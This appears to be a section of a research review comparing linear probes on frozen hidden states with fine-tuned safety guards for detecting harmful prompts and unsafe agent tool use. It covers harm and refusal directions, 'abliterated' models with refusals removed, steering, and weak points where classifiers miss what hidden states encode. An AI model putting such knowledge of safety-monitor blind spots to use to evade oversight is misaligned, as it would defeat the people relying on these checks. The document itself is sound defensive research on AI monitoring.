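Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) considers a reader with limited computing power. An encrypted message contains the same information as the plain text, but a reader who can't break the code gets nothing from it, so decryption increases the usable information.

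To measure this, they choose a class V of permitted predictors, such as all linear probes, and find the lowest average log-loss that any of them can reach:

H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of E[−log f(Y | X)]

The usable information is the improvement over predicting without the input, written ∅:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

If half of the texts are harmful, predicting 50% every time gives an average loss of 1 bit per text. If the best linear probe has an average loss of 0.2 bits, the vector has 0.8 bits of information about whether a text is harmful that linear probes can use.

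Suppose a user names account A or B and an agent then pays A or B, with all four combinations equally common. The payment is unsafe when the accounts differ. If a vector has one entry for the account named and one for the account paid, the best logistic regression gives every case a 50% probability of being unsafe, so the usable information is zero. If a later layer adds a third entry that is 1 only when the accounts differ, the usable information rises to 1 bit. The total information is 1 bit in both vectors. According to *Data Checklist* (2024), a feature can make existing information more usable but can't create any.

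A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks some information, since the model may encode it in a form that linear probes can't use. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version of the measure, which is the information usable beyond some other variable. For safety classifiers, the natural choice for that variable is the text's word counts. The measure then captures how much usable information the hidden state adds to the words alone.

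### Before safety training, and at which layer

Harmful prompts are about as easy to separate from harmless ones before safety training as after it. Llorente-Saguer compared three variants of each of four small models: the base model, the chat model, and an "abliterated" chat model, with weights edited to remove refusals. Within each family, the AUROC of the best linear head varied by at most 0.013, and removing refusals changed it by at most 0.003. A base model may have learned from safety content, though, because its pretraining text may include discussions of harmful requests and even chatbot refusals.

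Wang and colleagues also found little difference between base and chat models, but with much lower detection rates. Their classifiers, trained on one harmful and one benign dataset, caught 33% to 47% of AdvBench on base models and 34% to 43% on chat models. Equal scores before and after safety training could therefore also mean that the heads mostly detect vocabulary and style.

The evidence on layers is also mixed. When Jiao and Anderson fitted a probe to each of the 36 layers of Qwen3-4B, validation macro-F1 peaked at 80.9 at layer 22 and was still 79.0 at the last layer. They suggest that middle layers carry abstract meaning, which later layers convert into a prediction of the next token. A generative guard computes its verdict from the last layer, but the 1.9-point drop between layer 22 and the last layer is too small to explain much of the gap between guards and heads.

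On some tasks, the information is easy to extract in much earlier layers. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) tested a detector based on whether hidden-state entries are positive or negative. It separated harmful from benign prompts with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.99 within the first 12% of the layers on eight models. When the benign prompts used violent wording, such as "kill a runaway process", it reached 0.86 to 0.95 within the first 19% of the layers on seven of the eight models.

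A high score in the first layers can be a warning sign that a classifier will do poorly on texts from other sources. At the first layer, Wang and colleagues' classifiers were already 94% to 98% accurate on texts from their training sources, but they caught only 23% to 33% of AdvBench. At the middle layer they caught 32% to 46%, so the later computation helped somewhat, but not enough to make the classifiers useful.

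### Agent trajectories that differ in one detail

Jiao and Anderson's paired trajectories provide a much cleaner test, because it is harder to get the answer from vocabulary alone. In each of the 180 pairs, taken from TraceSafe, the messages and the agent's final action are identical, and only the definition of the tool the agent calls differs. In one pair, the agent logs in to Twitter with the user's password. The safe definition has parameters called "username" and "password", with descriptions. The unsafe one calls them "u" and "p" without descriptions, so it doesn't show which one takes the password.

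For each guard, the researchers subtracted its "safe" score from its "unsafe" score and counted how often the unsafe trajectory scored higher. All three guards (Qwen3Guard-4B, Llama Guard 3 8B and AgentDoG-4B) were at or below the 50% expected from guessing.

The researchers then examined each layer of the same models. They computed a direction by subtracting the average last-token state of the safe trajectories from that of the unsafe ones, and ranked held-out pairs along it. The best directions ranked up to 94% of pairs correctly in the guards and up to 98% in general-purpose models with no guard training.

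The direction in Qwen3-4B depends on which tool the agent used, and doesn't just detect a badly documented tool somewhere in the prompt. When the researchers edited a tool that the agent called, the direction ranked the edited trajectory above the original 98.1% of the time. In a placebo test, where they made the same edit to a tool that the agent never called, it did so only 54.4% of the time.

This is strong evidence that the models link an action to the definition of the tool involved, but weaker evidence that they represent the action as unsafe. The researchers fitted the direction to labelled pairs of exactly this kind, while the guards were not given such pairs and probably followed policies under which an undocumented parameter is no violation. A model could represent "this tool lacks a description" without connecting it to danger. The results on new benchmarks fit this interpretation.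 The single probe did much better than the guards on TraceSafe after training on it, but when trained only on the other five benchmarks, its macro-F1 on TraceSafe was 41.7 with Qwen and 51.0 with Llama, no better than guessing. The hidden states contained the distinction, but the probe did not learn it from the other benchmarks' labels.

The advantage of internal directions over the guards' outputs is also specific to tool use. For harmful content, Jiao and Anderson used 258 pairs of trajectories. Both trajectories in a pair have the same scenario and user request, such as a question about modifying a drone for attacks, but the agent answers in one and declines in the other. The guards' outputs ranked more than 70% of these pairs correctly, and the best direction in Qwen3-4B had no clear advantage at 73.3%.

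### How many directions there are

The directions for unsafe tool use and harmful content are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity close to zero through most layers of both general-purpose models. Poor estimates could produce the same result, because a badly estimated direction is close to random, and two random directions in a space with 2,560 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. To check for this, Jiao and Anderson split each set of pairs in half and estimated each direction twice. The two estimates of the same direction had a cosine of 0.81 on Qwen and 0.87 on Llama.

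Within a single benchmark, ATBench, a direction fitted to one kind of harm also ranked the other kind less accurately. The researchers had first removed the direction that separates unsafe trajectories in general from benign ones. The remaining readouts had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78 on their own kind of harm and 0.30 to 0.37 on the other. This test can't rule out a component common to both kinds, because it removes any such component first.

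One linear probe can still detect both unsafe tool use and harmful content, since its weighted sum can include a direction for each. In TACIT's probe, 23 of the 2,560 entries account for half of the score difference for unsafe tool use but only 11% of the difference for harmful content. A group of 16 entries accounts for half of the difference for harmful content but only 1% of the difference for unsafe tool use. Someone who trains a head only on harmful content should therefore not expect it to detect unsafe tool use.

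Even for a single kind of harm, the direction depends on how the developer extracts the vectors. On four chat models, Llorente-Saguer compared two pooling rules at the same layer. One takes the maximum of each entry over the tokens, and the other uses the last token of the prompt in its chat format. The two directions were about 73° apart, but each still separated harmful from benign prompts with an AUROC above 0.9 when applied to the other rule's vectors.

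Llorente-Saguer then deleted the last-token direction from all the vectors and fitted new heads. AUROC fell by between 0.19 and 0.40 on last-token vectors, but changed by at most 0.02 on max-pooled vectors. A study that reports "the harm direction" of a model has therefore found a direction that suits one extraction method. We can't tell from these measurements whether the two directions reflect one underlying feature or two.

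Training can also rotate the direction. Between the base and chat versions, it rotated by 17° to 39° in three of the families and by 73° in Gemma 3. On Gemma's chat model, the base model's direction caught only 17.5% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate, while a newly fitted direction caught 75.1%, so the information was still there but in a different direction. Such rotation isn't necessarily related to safety. Tsatsos found that 38 directions for unrelated labels rotated by similar amounts between base models and their reasoning successors.

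### Harmfulness and refusal

A chat model's internal state must differ depending on whether it is about to refuse or answer, so a classifier head could detect the coming refusal instead of the harmfulness of the request. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by examining harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless requests that it refuses.

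They compared hidden states at two tokens. At the last token of the user's instruction, harmful requests that the model accepted were close to other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the chat template's closing marks, the same requests were closer to other requests it accepted. Harmfulness is therefore easier to extract at the end of the user's text, and refusal just before the reply begins. The researchers built Latent Guard on the harmfulness signal. When Mishra and colleagues instead applied it just before the reply, its score largely tracked refusal, which fits this pattern.

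Zhao and colleagues also changed the hidden states directly, a method called steering. Adding either direction to the states of a harmless request made the model refuse it, so refusals alone couldn't distinguish the two directions. The researchers therefore appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model was to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer for harmless requests from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

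The result for harmfulness is convincing, because a push towards refusing would not produce "Certainly". The result for refusal is less convincing, because "No" is a typical refusal word. In the discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* on the forum LessWrong, one of the researchers confirmed that the plotted "refusal rate" in this test is the share of "No" answers. The refusal direction may only have made that word more likely, regardless of what the model had computed about harm.

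Llorente-Saguer's results with abliterated models also support the separation between harmfulness and refusal, since harmful prompts remained just as detectable after refusals were removed. *HARC* (2026) also reports separable directions, and describes a fine-tuning method that links them so that detecting harm leads more reliably to refusing. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more across risk categories than refusal directions do. Jiao and Anderson similarly found different directions for different harms in trajectories.

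### Three explanations for parity

Heads on frozen vectors can match fine-tuned guards for at least three reasons, which have different consequences.

**Fine-tuning mostly teaches a readout.** On this view, pretraining already makes harm easy to extract, and fine-tuning mainly connects it to the verdict. The two designs are closer than they look. A guard's score for "unsafe" over "safe" is

m = (u_unsafe − u_safe) · h

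where h is the last hidden state and each u is the learned output vector for a word. That is a linear probe on the final layer, and full fine-tuning can change both h and the weights. The matched comparison on agent trajectories supports this explanation best, because fine-tuning the backbone barely improved a head that uses many layers. It helped a single-layer probe more, which suggests that fine-tuning also gathers information from several layers into one place.

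**Training teaches a labelling policy.** On this explanation, classifiers improve by learning which cases the annotators count as harmful. This explains much of heads' lead over released guards, and why the probe collapsed on TraceSafe when it had no TraceSafe labels. It can't by itself explain why a head matches a fine-tuned model when both are trained on the same labels, since both have learned the same policy.

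**Both classifiers exploit the same surface cues.** If words and style nearly determine the label, any reasonable classifier scores well and the backbone hardly matters. Word-sequence baselines have shown how often this happens. Punctuation alone can be enough. Every AdvBench prompt ends with a full stop and almost no Alpaca instruction does, so a classifier that checks only the final character separates the two with an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before fitting anything, but a study that pairs these datasets without doing so could report a high score for a probe that detects only full stops.

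Surface cues are the simplest explanation for near-perfect scores on benchmarks whose harmful and benign texts come from different sources. They can't explain the results on the tool-use pairs, where the placebo contained the same edit, and they explain only part of the performance on XSTest, where probes clearly beat text-only classifiers. The readout explanation seems the most likely one for the matched results on agents, with the labels determining which of the available distinctions a classifier uses.

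Researchers can separate these explanations with controls:

| Control | What the researcher does | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained backbone | Fits the same head on a network with random weights | How much pretraining adds |
| Shuffled labels | Refits the head many times with labels assigned at random | Which scores could arise by luck |
| Text-only classifier | Trains on words or characters from the same texts | How much surface cues explain |
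| Second policy | Relabels the same texts under different rules | How much depends on the labels |
| Intervention | Removes or adds a direction while the model runs | Whether the model's behaviour depends on it |

Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, show how to use an untrained backbone. Their task was to find who did what to whom in a sentence, not to detect harm. They computed the share of the achievable gain that pretraining supplies:

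share = (F1_frozen − F1_random) / (F1_full − F1_random)

In the largest model, which has 57 million parameters outside the embeddings, the F1 was 26.1 with random weights, 44.7 with a frozen pretrained network and 65.8 after full fine-tuning. The frozen network therefore achieved 47% of full fine-tuning's gain over random weights, compared with 60% in the smallest model. Pretraining's contribution grew with model size, but fine-tuning's grew faster. So for this task, fine-tuning did far more than add a readout to the pretrained network, although these models are tiny by current standards and the researchers also trained the word embeddings in the random and frozen versions.

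An untrained backbone may be a strong baseline for harm detection. Its random weights still give different words different vectors, so a classifier head on top of it could also score well on a benchmark where word counts are nearly enough. Without that baseline, a high score from frozen embeddings is weak evidence of what pretraining contributed.

### Readable does not mean used

A head can detect a property that does not affect the model's behaviour. If harmful prompts in the training data tend to be longer, a head can score well by detecting length in the hidden states, even if the model does not use length itself. Llorente-Saguer gives the same caveat about the fitted harm directions, which separate the classes but need not be the features that the model uses in its computation.

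To find out whether a model uses information it encodes, researchers have to change that information and watch the behaviour. Griffiths and Musolesi switched off neurons that responded selectively to the agent of a sentence, the person or thing that acts. These neurons were important for the task in small models but interfered with it in larger ones, even though they still responded to the same role. Zhao and colleagues' steering experiments have a similar purpose, and they support the harmfulness direction better than any probe score could. Still, adding a large vector may produce hidden states that no real prompt would, so a steering effect shows only that a direction can influence the answer, which it may not normally do.

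An operator who only wants to flag harmful prompts can rely on a feature that correlates with harm but that the model doesn't use, as long as the correlation holds. Such a feature is less reassuring when someone is trying to evade the classifier, because removing it may not stop the model from giving the harmful answer.

### When the output is only badly calibrated

Conversely, a model's output may contain the information that a probe finds even when the model's answer is wrong. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave Qwen3 models 1,200 logic problems, each asking whether a conclusion follows from some premises. Half of the conclusions were valid, and each of the others had one change that made it invalid. The 0.6-billion-parameter model answered "YES" to every problem, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A linear probe on its hidden states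 had an AUROC of 0.964 on logical structures that were not in the probe's training data.

The model's output margin, the score for "YES" minus the score for "NO", also carried information about validity, and it can be calculated without a probe or training. Valid conclusions usually got higher margins than invalid ones (AUROC 0.887), but every margin was above zero, and the average was 4.6 standard deviations above it. Moving the threshold by a single number fitted on other logical structures raised the accuracy to 81.0%. Subtracting the median margin gave the same accuracy and requires knowing only that half of the conclusions are valid.

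| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, choosing "YES" or "NO" | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a new threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the output margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The probe beats the output by 0.076 in AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, for the smallest model and by about 0.01 for the others. Giving the smallest model four worked examples raised its accuracy to 81.4%, nearly the same effect as the new threshold. The examples moved the margins to the middle and largely preserved their order.

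Villuri and colleagues distinguish three situations. If the margin ranks cases well but the answers are poor, the threshold is wrong. If a probe ranks cases well and the margin doesn't, the output misses information that the hidden states contain. If neither ranks them well, a linear probe has nothing to recover. They found the third situation on a task that required following four to six moves on a grid, where the margin had an AUROC of 0.54 and the probe 0.58.

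The same check helps explain some of the guard results. On TraceSafe as a whole, Qwen3Guard-4B's macro-F1 rose from 34.7 to 64.9 when Jiao and Anderson reset its threshold, so poor calibration accounted for much of its low original score. A new threshold would not help with the tool-use pairs, because the guards' scores failed to rank those trajectories at all. For these pairs, the hidden states contain information that the output lacks, though, as noted earlier, the guards' policies may never have required them to report it.

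Comparing a probe only with a model's written answers at the default threshold therefore exaggerates what the probe detects. Villuri and colleagues recommend reporting the margin as a baseline, but even that may not be enough for free-form answers. When models wrote out their own conclusions, ten simple features of the visible text, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted which conclusions were correct as well as or better than the probes did. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the text features had an AUROC of 0.947 and the hidden states 0.818, mostly because the wrong answers were easily recognisable fragments.
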